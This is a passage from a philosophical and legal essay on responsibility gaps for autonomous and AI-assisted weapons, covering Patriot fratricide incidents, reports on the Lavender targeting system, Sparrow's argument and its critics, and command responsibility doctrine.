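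A weapon's error rate also depends on what its errors are counted against, which complicates Himmelreich's claim that a commander can learn from testing how often a weapon will err. US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the invasion, nine times against ballistic missiles and twice against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. An officer who knew only the second figure could honestly have thought the system very safe for friendly aircraft.

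The figures differ because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one, according to the Defense Science Board. At that ratio, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft makes a large share of the launches wrong. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. A failure rate measured under one set of conditions can therefore mislead a commander who uses the weapon under another. Whether that excuses her depends on whether she should have seen that the conditions had changed.

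Any gap in the Tornado case looks circumstantial. Narrower criteria, the missing codes, a working radio link or better training might each have saved the crew without reducing what the software could do on its own. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, which goes further because it takes some decisions away from the machine.

### Twenty seconds per name: the Lavender reports

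The Patriot crew had a minute and believed that a missile was coming at them. Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe much shorter checks without that kind of emergency. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though a sample check had suggested that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

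The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and they imply that different people are responsible. If the officers are right, the person who approved a name had almost no chance to discover an error, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever introduced the procedure. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and a superior who knew the rate could have calculated this. If the military is right, analysts had a real opportunity to check, and an analyst who checked carelessly is to blame. Neither account leaves an obvious responsibility gap, although on the officers' account it would be easy to blame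 the wrong person.

### Measuring the operator's share

Someone who approves nearly everything a machine recommends seems to contribute very little, even if no strike can go ahead without her. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this contribution by how uncertain the outcome still is once we know what the automation has advised. In their model, any remaining uncertainty must come from the human, so they treat it as the human's share.

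They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for something certain. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Let *Y* be the software's classification (target or not) and *Z* the outcome (strike or no strike). The human share is then

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)},$$

where the numerator is the average uncertainty about the strike that is left when one knows the classification. The share is 0 if the classification settles the outcome completely, and 1 if the classification tells us nothing about it.

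Suppose that strikes and non-strikes are equally likely, so that *H(Z)* is 1 bit. The operator departs from the software's advice in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in both directions. The remaining uncertainty is

$$H(0.05) = -0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29,$$

so her share is about 0.29. If she departs from the advice in only 1 per cent of cases, it falls to about 0.08. The same calculation for other rates gives the following shares.

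| Cases in which the operator departs from the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last two rows show why the score measures causal share and not blame. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin over each strike departs from the advice half the time and gets the highest possible score, although she is behaving atrociously. An operator who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her choice. A conscientious operator who examines every case and finds that the software was right each time also scores 0, the same as someone who clicks "approve" without looking.

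Blame depends on what the operator knew, what she could have found out and whether she took enough care, but the formula includes none of these. The measure is also an average over many cases, so we cannot use it to determine how much she contributed to a particular strike. The part it assigns to the automation includes the choices of the engineers who set the software's thresholds, so a low score for the operator does not mean that people had little influence overall.

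The model is more useful for judging a system before anyone uses it. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies objects and a human who has an independent source of information about them. If the software is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, a rational human relies on it so heavily that her share of responsibility drops below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, her share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because she gains little from poor advice.

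Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading when the human contributes little. In their model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval (in the loop) or goes ahead unless she stops it (on the loop), because she receives the same information and makes the final decision either way.

That result holds only because the model leaves out time. If an operator does not decide in time, a weapon that needs her approval will not fire, but one that proceeds by default will. The model also assumes that the operator is rational and knows exactly how reliable the software is, which Douer and Meyer call a best case. The Patriot crews had been taught to trust the system without being told about its faults, so their real contribution may have been smaller than that of an ideally informed crew with the same screens.

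### What an inquiry can recover

After a bad strike, investigators have to find out what happened and what the people involved knew. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how these investigations already go wrong with conventional weapons. Critics of internal military investigations complain of insufficient or missing recordings and a bias towards military over civilian sources. They also say that investigators usually treat each incident as a stand-alone event and so miss recurring failures. Outside investigators mostly depend on what the state is willing to share.

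With machine learning, investigators may be able to see a system's inputs and outputs but not how it got from one to the other. This makes it harder to tell a design defect from a user's malice or from systemic negligence by the state. Bo and colleagues point out that past investigations already faced criticism for too readily finding a regrettable accident where there might have been misconduct or a systemic problem.

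Opacity can also affect responsibility before the strike. Like Sparrow's fighter pilot, who sees other aircraft only as icons, a supervisor may be unable to notice that the software has relied on something irrelevant, and this may excuse him. If an investigator later cannot tell what the software relied on, that ignorance does not excuse anyone, even if it has the same technical cause. A system that could show what it relied on might help both the supervisor and the investigator, provided that the supervisor had time to read the explanation.

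More software could also make inquiries easier, as Dan Saxon suggested of the recording systems on drones. Bo and colleagues quote the British government's similar view that automatic recording might improve accountability. But designers have to make the system keep a useful log, and the state has to let investigators read it. Even then, the log may not show what the operator understood or what her superiors had told her to ignore. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure, despite several official investigations.

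### Blame for the nearest operator

When investigators cannot separate the causes of an incident, the operator is the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of a highly automated system may take the blame even though they had little control over what it did, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

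In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) distinguishes "bad apples", who commit crimes on purpose, and "mad apples", who can no longer be responsible for their actions, from "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military has placed in untenable positions. Layers of software nudge or coerce cooked apples into complying with an algorithm's assessment. They may well have an excuse, since they lack knowledge or control. Devitt nevertheless expects society to punish these operators after an incident because it wants somebody to be accountable, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

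The Patriot cases support this only in part. Official investigators accepted that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. They looked for faults in the rules, the training and the equipment rather than making the crew a scapegoat. The F/A-18 case fits Devitt's worry better. The public summary reported that soldiers had violated procedures but did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet, so readers could not tell whether anyone else was at fault. That doesn't show that the soldiers were innocent, and the full investigation may have treated them fairly.

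Devitt also draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", which results from an institution's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that militaries often misclassify systemic harm as accidental and tend to attribute disproportionate civilian deaths to individuals. Whether an army calls such a strike an accident or punishes an operator who may have a good excuse, the officers who wrote the procedure escape scrutiny, and the next operator still has only a few seconds to decide.

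## The argument that autonomy itself leaves no one responsible

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon can kill without any human or machine being responsible, and that using one is therefore unjust. A working radio link might have saved the Tornado's crew, and a link between two databases might have saved the children in Minab. But if Sparrow's argument is sound, it applies even to an army that has fixed every failure of this kind.

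### Sparrow's argument

The argument proceeds by elimination:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody is responsible for each death it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the commander who sent it into action, and the machine itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
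4. The commander is not responsible, because she did not control the machine's decision.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible for the death.
7. So an army that uses such weapons does not fight justly.

Sparrow calls responsibility "a fundamental condition of fighting a just war". Himmelreich links this to the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that there can be no justice in war without people who are ultimately responsible. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He excludes the machine because he thinks we can punish only something that can suffer. Schieman's draft paper criticising the argument, *The Soldier’s Share*, quotes the general principle used to exclude the humans, which is that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else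 responsible for its actions".

Sparrow uses a comparison with child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to clear everyone else of responsibility and yet not be responsible itself. A ten-year-old with a rifle chooses whom to shoot, and the officer who sent him may have little control over that choice, but the boy does not understand killing well enough to be fully responsible for it. Sparrow thinks that one of several strong objections to using child soldiers is that nobody is properly responsible for the deaths they cause.

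For the conclusion to be true in principle, and not only of badly run deployments, the programmers and the commander must escape responsibility because the machine made the choice, even when they were careful and well informed. If they escape it only because nobody gave them the test results, the gap is circumstantial. The argument must also consider everyone else who might be responsible. Finally, the weapon must be in the same middle range of autonomy as the child. A less autonomous weapon is like a long-range shell, for which Sparrow himself holds the officer responsible, and a more autonomous one may be responsible for its own actions.

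According to Schieman, the weapons that worry Sparrow have internal states roughly comparable to beliefs, values and possibly desires. A drone that merely misclassifies what its camera shows may not have such states. If so, Sparrow's argument would not apply to the drone that misidentifies the surrendering column, though it might apply to the machine in Sparrow's version of the case, which bombs the soldiers for a reason.

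### Does every death need someone responsible?

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. If a careful pilot kills surrendering soldiers because smoke hid their white flags, nobody is to blame, but few people would conclude that her army was fighting unjustly. A defender of the argument can restrict the premise to deaths for which a human in the machine's place would have been responsible.

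This brings the premise close to Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, so it shares a problem he notices in that definition, which also covers animals. If a bear kills a hiker, nobody is responsible, but a person who had done the same would be. The case fits the definition, yet hardly anyone thinks it involves a responsibility gap. A defender can reply that nobody sent the bear, whereas an army chose to send the weapon. That distinction is fair, but it points back to the people who made the choice, and the rest of the argument is supposed to show that they are not responsible.

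### The programmers

The comparison with parents understates the programmers' responsibility. Unlike parents, people who build weapons design their product for a purpose, test it under simulated conditions and sell it with a stated error rate. Each of these steps gives them an opportunity to prevent harm.

In a hard case, however, the programmers have used these opportunities well and warned the buyer about the remaining errors. Sparrow then lets responsibility pass to whoever deploys the weapon. This is plausible, but it makes the programmers' innocence depend partly on someone else taking on responsibility. If the commander is not responsible either, one can ask why the manufacturer was entitled to sell a weapon whose errors no buyer could answer for. The argument therefore depends mainly on its claims about the commander.

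### What a commander controls

Sparrow objects that armies would be blaming people for the actions of machines "whose decisions they did not control". Himmelreich responds with a definition, which he calls robust tracking control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give for which two things are true:

1. If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
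2. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An order can be any instruction that the weapon can process. The definition is demanding, because it is not enough for the order to make the outcome more likely. Applied to orders for an autonomous drone, it gives these results:

| Order | Outcome | Occurs whenever she gives the order? | Absent whenever she doesn't? | Control? |
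|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb this compound | The drone bombs the compound | yes, if the drone is reliable | yes | yes |
| Patrol and engage legitimate targets | The drone bombs this particular target | no | yes | no |
| Patrol and engage legitimate targets | The drone flies, and bombs some targets or none | yes | yes | yes |

So autonomy does not always remove control, even over a particular strike. With the patrol order, the commander does not control which target the drone picks, but she does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. She decides whether the drone flies at all, with every risk that involves, so her control is real even though the outcome "some targets or none" covers everything that can happen after take-off.

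To show that this can be enough, he imagines a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, but not which one. Nobody would excuse him for the victim's death just because the machine picked her.

The killer wants somebody to die, whereas the drone's commander does not want it to bomb surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich's example of an agent with good intentions is a commander who orders rangers to attempt a dangerous mountain rescue, in which both the injured climber and a ranger die. He thinks she has to answer for taking the risk, but is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless. The commander of a well-tested drone is much more like the rescue commander than the killer. Together, the examples show that lack of control over the particular death is no excuse, but they do not show that the drone's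 commander is to blame.

One can also resist Sparrow's argument without accepting this definition. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control whether the drone bombs this particular target.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of this particular target.

He gives up the last of these and holds her responsible for the risk instead. Philosophers who use a weaker notion of control can deny the first. Others deny that responsibility always requires control over the outcome, because one can trace an outcome back to an earlier choice, as when a driver gets drunk and then crashes. Each of these positions has difficulties, but Sparrow's argument succeeds only if all of them are wrong.

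Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an event can be and still belong to the risk that a commander controls. His definition also has trouble with overlapping commands. If another officer would have launched the drone anyway, it would have flown without the first officer's order, so she fails the second condition. He sets this aside by assuming that each commander has a separate area of authority, but such overlaps are common in real headquarters. He offers his conditions only as sufficient for control, so failing one does not prove that she had none.

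### Knowing that the weapon is unpredictable

Miller (2025) argues that if politicians or commanders deploy a weapon that they knew, or should have known, would behave unpredictably and might kill many people, they are morally responsible when their decision leads to unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse people, but on Miller's view it is part of what they must answer for.

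Miller supports this with a precautionary principle. If leaders cannot tell how far a weapon will comply with the rules of war, they should hold back, and if they don't, they are responsible for the bad results. How far they should hold back depends on the weapon and the place. Miller's example of a modest risk is a short-range drone that carries a small explosive charge, cannot learn during the mission, and flies over trenches that civilians left long ago.

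The argument is convincing when the deployment was reckless, but Sparrow can agree about such cases. It is less clear what follows if the commander took every sensible precaution and the risk was acceptable. Miller's wording suggests that a knowing decision and an unjust result are enough to make the commander responsible. If "responsible" means blameworthy, then the commander of the mountain rescue would also be to blame.

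Someone can deny the gap without approving of the weapons. Miller would still prohibit those that leave the human out of the loop, because only people can understand moral principles and follow them as such.

### Tools, agents and teenagers

Excluding the commander from responsibility assumes that the machine really makes its own decision. In a 2018 paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that it is incoherent to treat the weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view there are two options, and neither leaves a special problem of responsibility. Either the weapon is a genuine agent, and we should treat it like any other agent, or it is a human institution in physical form, made up of decisions that people took earlier.

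The child soldier example is a good reply to the charge of incoherence. A child soldier decides whom to shoot but is not fully responsible for it, so an agent can coherently have both features. But the example is also awkward for Sparrow, because people usually blame the officer who gave the child a rifle rather than conclude that nobody is responsible.

Schieman also classes autonomous weapons as tools, though sophisticated ones. He borrows the philosopher Heather Roff's distinction between governing oneself by one's own laws and having a delegated power to carry out a task. A drone that chooses targets has only a delegated power. If Sparrow's principle about autonomous agents applies only to those who pursue their own ends, it does not apply to the drone. Schieman argues that it may not apply to soldiers either, because they kill on behalf of a political community and always share responsibility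 in war with their commanders.

His example of such a tool is Captor, an undersea mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s. When it detected a sound like that of a Soviet submarine, it launched a torpedo. Like any such system, it must have had an error rate, but commanders chose where, when and how to use it, and could keep it away from civilian shipping. Schieman considers them responsible for these choices. The Navy's Aegis air defence system can fire without human approval, but crews generally reserve that mode for last-ditch defence against missiles that are already close.

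Captor could recognise one type of noise and attack its source. Schieman admits that responsibility is harder to assess when a machine seems intelligent in many situations but lacks the moral understanding its behaviour suggests. He compares such machines to teenagers, who have more legal freedom than children but less than adults. He argues that the people who decide what a machine may do should likewise give it less freedom than it appears able to handle, and that they are responsible for where they set the limit. He therefore disagrees with Sparrow, who sees such a machine as a young agent for whose acts nobody is responsible.

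Schieman uses the case of Steven Green, a US soldier in Iraq, to show how commanders can share the blame for their subordinates' crimes. Green and others from his platoon raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and little sister. He had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The officers who left him on duty were to blame for doing so, whatever Green himself deserved.

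However, this is a clear case of ignored warnings, so it does not help with the commander who ignored none. Schieman would blame her for incompetence as well as for malice, and if that seems unfair, he is inclined to say "so much the worse for fairness". But incompetence involves a mistake, and she made none if she judged the drone's reliability correctly and the strike was one of the rare errors she had allowed for. An army could still hold her liable, and Sparrow's complaint about blaming people for decisions they did not control would then be justified.

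### Too many people to answer

Sparrow considers only three candidates for responsibility, although many people work on a modern weapon. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, there is usually an abundance of responsible people and no gap. By "responsible" he means answerable rather than blameworthy.

He starts from a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, people would rightly find this callous. Kiener concludes that he owes the parents an answer, even if all he can tell them is that he took care and failed. More generally, a person is answerable for a harm if

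1. she caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault. He supports it with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it favours. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, once an accident has happened, the driver's duty to guard against accidents becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the driver, not as conclusive proof.

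With AI, many people can meet both conditions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose engineer, Carol, programmed it to speed up on clear roads. The car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Its owner, Dan, has bought fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers or regulators who also contributed. The extra people do not reduce anyone's answerability, because responsibility is not something "to be cut up, like a pie", as Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Only people who made no actual contribution are not answerable, such as the designer of a backup system that would have caused the crash if something else had not done so first.

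The commander, the programmers, the testers and the officers who approved the drone would probably all be answerable for the bombing of the column. Kiener sees the real difficulty as practical, because there may be too many of them to question everyone, and singling out a few arbitrarily would be unjust.

One objection is that answering for something is not the same as taking the blame for it. The families might hear a dozen explanations, each from someone who did nothing wrong. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. He thinks that if people had a fair and workable system for making one another answer, it would be unclear why they would also need blame, unless the answers revealed that somebody was at fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to explain that need.

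Kiener's own example suggests an explanation. No one feels that a culprit is missing in the lorry driver's case, because he drove as well as anyone could. The drone's case is different if a competent soldier would have recognised the surrender, because the deaths then resulted from a misjudgement for which the families could have blamed a soldier. Having many people who can answer for the deaths does not make up for having no one to blame, unless blame was never important. If responsibility means accountability, Kiener has shown that many people owe the families something, but a gap in blame can remain.

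### Responsibility for deploying and for killing

The best reply to Sparrow's critics is that the many people they identify are responsible for something other than the killings. The commander is responsible for deciding to deploy the drone, but the families are asking who is responsible for killing these particular soldiers. Himmelreich partly concedes this, since he thinks a commander can be responsible in a serious way without being responsible for the bombing as such.

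This reply also addresses an apparent inconsistency in Sparrow's argument. If it is unjust to use such weapons, then a commander who knows this and uses one acts wrongly, and it seems strange to say that nobody is responsible for the result. The defender can say that she acts wrongly by using the weapon, just as the officer acts wrongly by sending the ten-year-old into battle, but that neither of them made the choice to kill.

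If separating the decision from the deaths always removed blame, though, it would also excuse an artillery officer who recklessly shells a village. He decides only to fire and does not choose which villagers will die, but he is still to blame for their deaths. If a commander had no good reason to accept the drone's error rate, she is to blame for the dead soldiers in the same way. The distinction can protect her from blame only if the deployment was justified, and the artillery officer would also be protected if his shelling were justified.

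The drone still differs from a stray shell because it misjudged its target. It put the column in the wrong category, and a soldier who did that with white flags in plain view would be to blame. When a human subordinate kills wrongly, the army can blame him, and also his commander if she was at fault. If a drone takes his place, the commander's responsibility stays roughly the same, but what Schieman calls the soldier's share of responsibility no longer clearly belongs to anyone. Schieman thinks it falls to the commander and others, but in a hard case they have done nothing to deserve it.

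This part of Sparrow's argument holds. It describes a conceptual gap because, as long as the drone makes the choice, better testing and supervision would not give anyone the share of responsibility that a soldier would bear for making it. This is a narrower claim than that nobody is responsible for anything.

This gap may not be a good reason to keep the drone on the ground. Suppose that human pilots would wrongly kill surrendering soldiers in 20 of 10,000 attacks, and drones in 10. There would be a pilot to blame for some of the 20, but there might be nobody to blame for the 10. Sparrow's first premise implies that the army should still send the pilots, even though more people would die wrongfully. Sparrow thinks the least we owe our enemies, out of respect, is that somebody accept responsibility for their deaths. That matters, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh ten more wrongful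 killings, especially if the commander can show some of the same respect by answering to the families.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon*, an April 2026 preprint, tries to prove mathematically that autonomy can make it impossible to assign responsibility. It studies groups of people and AI agents that influence one another's actions, which it calls human-agent collectives. The theorem applies if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one machine. For example, an officer might redirect a drone in response to its reports, while the drone adapts to her directions.

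The proof uses two of the paper's measures of autonomy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine's executive autonomy is the probability that it takes an action its supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. $\Lambda$ is the lowest product of these two values among the machines in the loop.

Let $r_i$ be the share of responsibility that falls to agent $i$ for some type of outcome, and let $k_i$ be the probability with which that agent could foresee the outcome, given its own action and information. The paper lays down four axioms for a legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

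- Attributability: $r_i$ is above zero only if agent $i$ made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability: no agent's share exceeds its foresight, so $r_i \le k_i$.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof considers an outcome that depends only on the $n$ members of a loop. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share. A preliminary result states that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$, because each has to predict what a partly independent machine will do. Foreseeability then limits every share to $1-\Lambda$, so that

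$$1=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i \;\le\; n(1-\Lambda).$$

This is impossible if $\Lambda$ is greater than $1-1/n$, which the paper calls the accountability horizon. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. For a loop of an officer, a reconnaissance drone and an attack drone, the threshold is about 0.67. If $\Lambda$ is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it goes to nobody.

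The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 randomly generated groups. The results match the theorem perfectly, but the simulations apply the theorem's own formulas to invented numbers. As the paper acknowledges, they therefore test only whether the model is internally consistent.

A more serious problem is that the preliminary result relies on an invalid inference, from a limit on how much information someone has about the machine to a limit on how probable an outcome can seem to her. A drone might ignore its supervisor and fire at nearly everything it sees. Its beliefs do not depend on hers and she would approve almost none of its strikes, so $\Lambda$ is close to 1 and the result implies that her foresight is close to 0. Yet she can predict with near certainty that it will fire.

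The axioms also conflict in cases that involve no machine. A man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so Foreseeability allows him at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else contributed, and Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. The paper's proof that responsibility is assignable below the threshold assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which excludes cases like this without a good reason. Anyone who thinks the man is fully responsible for the death should reject Foreseeability as the paper states it. Kiener would reject Completeness, because if two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, their shares add up to 2.

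Even below the threshold, the theorem is less reassuring than it seems, because machines can also receive shares of responsibility. In a loop of one officer and two drones with a $\Lambda$ of 0.6, the officer can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and the drones have to bear the rest. Sparrow and most of his critics would say that nobody is responsible for the drones' share.

The paper claims that more transparency cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. This does not prove a conceptual gap, because the claim depends on how the paper measures autonomy. If a better display lets the officer follow what the drone believes, the paper counts this as a loss of epistemic autonomy, even though the drone may still find and attack its targets unaided. A gap that a better display can close is circumstantial in the sense used here.

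### Whether a chain of command meets the conditions

The preprint contains no military example, but its conditions don't fit the standard cases well. In the story of the surrendering column, the commander gives an order and the drone carries it out alone. If they have no further contact, there is no feedback loop, and according to the paper, responsibility can then always be assigned, however autonomous the machine is. The theorem would more readily apply to a drone under close supervision.

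The threshold is also very high for a weapon. It is lowest, at 0.5, for a loop of one officer and one drone. To exceed it, the drone's executive autonomy must be above 0.5, which means that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve more than half the time. Sending out such a weapon would be reckless, and the case would be an easy one. (The paper also uses executive autonomy for the proportion of a machine's behaviour that comes from its own policy. That could be high in a well-behaved drone, but the two quantities are not the same.)

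A chain of command easily satisfies the Non-vacuity axiom, since there is always an officer in charge. It satisfies Attributability when the officer sent the weapon, but not always otherwise. The doctrine of command responsibility also covers superiors who learn of a crime afterwards and fail to punish it, though they made no causal difference to the crime.

Military practice conflicts more openly with Foreseeability and Completeness. Schieman cites the standard named after General Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for failing to prevent atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The standard judges a commander by what he should have known, not only what he knew, whereas Foreseeability limits his share of responsibility by the information he had. Armies also don't divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1, as Completeness requires. Blaming Green's officers for leaving him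 on duty does not reduce the blame Green deserves.

A proof that an army cannot satisfy all of these axioms matters little if the army already violates them. The theorem would support a responsibility gap only if armies ought to satisfy the axioms, and in particular only if it is always unfair to hold a commander responsible beyond the probability she could assign to the outcome. The case of the man with the revolver is a reason to doubt that this is always unfair.

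## Gaps that come from the concept of responsibility

When a drone replaces a soldier, the blame that the soldier would have borne for a wrongful killing no longer clearly belongs to anyone. Every weapon has a commander who is responsible for it, but this means that she has duties concerning the weapon, not that she is to blame for the deaths it causes. A gap can arise, or stay hidden, when people decide who has the duties and assume this also settles who will be at fault. Hin-Yan Liu's conceptual problem concerns this kind of substitution of one sense of responsibility for another, and the clearest military example is command responsibility.

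### What command responsibility requires

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes of their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, traces it from the trial of General Yamashita in 1945 to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. For a military commander, the doctrine requires roughly the following:

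1. The people who committed the crimes were her subordinates.
2. She had effective control over them, which courts understand as the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
3. She knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to.
4. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes.

A commander trains her soldiers, gives them orders and can discipline them, but a drone's behaviour comes largely from engineers she has never met. Zamani cites the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro, who considers it particularly difficult to establish a superior-subordinate relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon.

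Zamani also thinks it nearly impossible to show effective control when the human is out of the loop. This seems too strong with respect to prevention. The commander can keep the drone on the ground or confine it to one area, and Himmelreich would count this as control over whether it puts anyone at risk. But the commander may be unable to stop a particular attack, and she cannot punish the drone in any sense a court would recognise.

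Anyone who says a commander "should have known" assumes that a competent commander would understand the warning signs. Zamani doubts that commanders understand autonomous systems well enough for this standard to make sense, since sometimes even the developers cannot explain an output. This difficulty is at least partly circumstantial. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders know a system's actual limits, rather than only having a vague idea that something could go wrong. The standard would be much fairer to commanders with such training.

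Training does not help meet the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime. War crimes under the Rome Statute generally require intent and knowledge, and according to Zamani, the court declined in *Katanga* to extend this to people who foresee a risk and accept it. A drone has no intent, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. The commander's own state of mind is less of an obstacle because Article 28 sets a lower standard for it.

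A pilot who bombs soldiers knowing that they have surrendered commits a war crime, and a superior who let him do it can be liable for that crime under command responsibility. In Sparrow's version of the surrendering column, a machine does the same thing without committing a crime, so the superior cannot be liable under that doctrine. In Himmelreich's version, the drone mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets. A pilot who honestly made that mistake would probably lack the necessary intent too, even if he had been careless, and his commander would not be liable under the doctrine either. For simple misidentification, then, the drone does not create the gap in command responsibility, which already exists with human pilots.

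### From holding a post to being at fault

Lawmakers could drop the requirement of a subordinate's crime and make commanders liable for every unlawful killing by their drones. As with any such law, this would settle only who is liable, but the following argument makes the killing look like the commander's fault too:

1. The commander is responsible for the drone.
2. The drone wrongly killed the soldiers.
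3. So the commander is responsible for wrongly killing the soldiers.

In this argument, "responsible" first means that she has a duty to supervise and later means that she deserves blame. The conclusion follows only if she also neglected her duty and the neglect contributed to the deaths, but in a hard case she did not neglect it.

The existing doctrine avoids this mistake because it convicts only commanders who failed to do something they should have done. But lawyers disagree about what such a commander is guilty of. Most courts have treated the doctrine as a form of liability for the subordinates' crimes, while some judges and scholars see a separate offence of omission. Under either view, people can also blame the killers when the subordinates are human. When the subordinate is a drone, nobody is convicted of the killing if the commander is convicted only of omission. If the commander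 is convicted of the killing, they bear a share of guilt that would otherwise have been a soldier's.

Other legal proposals substitute something else for intent. Zamani describes Alice Giannini's suggestion that systemic indifference to civilian harm, embedded in a weapon's design or oversight, could replace intent. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that some code, such as code that systematically targets protected people, shows an "algorithmic mens rea", or guilty mind. Indifference is a fault, so Giannini's substitute at least identifies people who did something wrong. A pattern in code reflects a person's state of mind only if someone put it there deliberately, in which case that person is culpable in the ordinary way.

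A defence ministry that appoints an "accountable officer" for each drone may still leave a responsibility gap. Suppose that after a bad strike, the officer shows that she did everything her post required. The engineers and testers show that they did their jobs too, and add that the ministry had made her accountable. The ministry can name a responsible person, but the victims' families have nobody they can fittingly blame. Appointing a second officer to watch the first would not solve this, because the second officer could also perform every duty faultlessly.

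The appointment still does some good, because the officer owes the families an explanation and investigators can more easily prove any neglect of her duties. Confusion about the word "responsible" probably did not create this gap. If the ministry had kept the word's meanings apart, there would still have been no culprit, but the ministry would have known this before the strike.

### The problem of many hands

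In a large organisation, many people can also have duties without anyone being at fault. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) analyses climate change as an example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by van de Poel and others, quotes a more specific definition. Under that definition, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual morally responsible for it.

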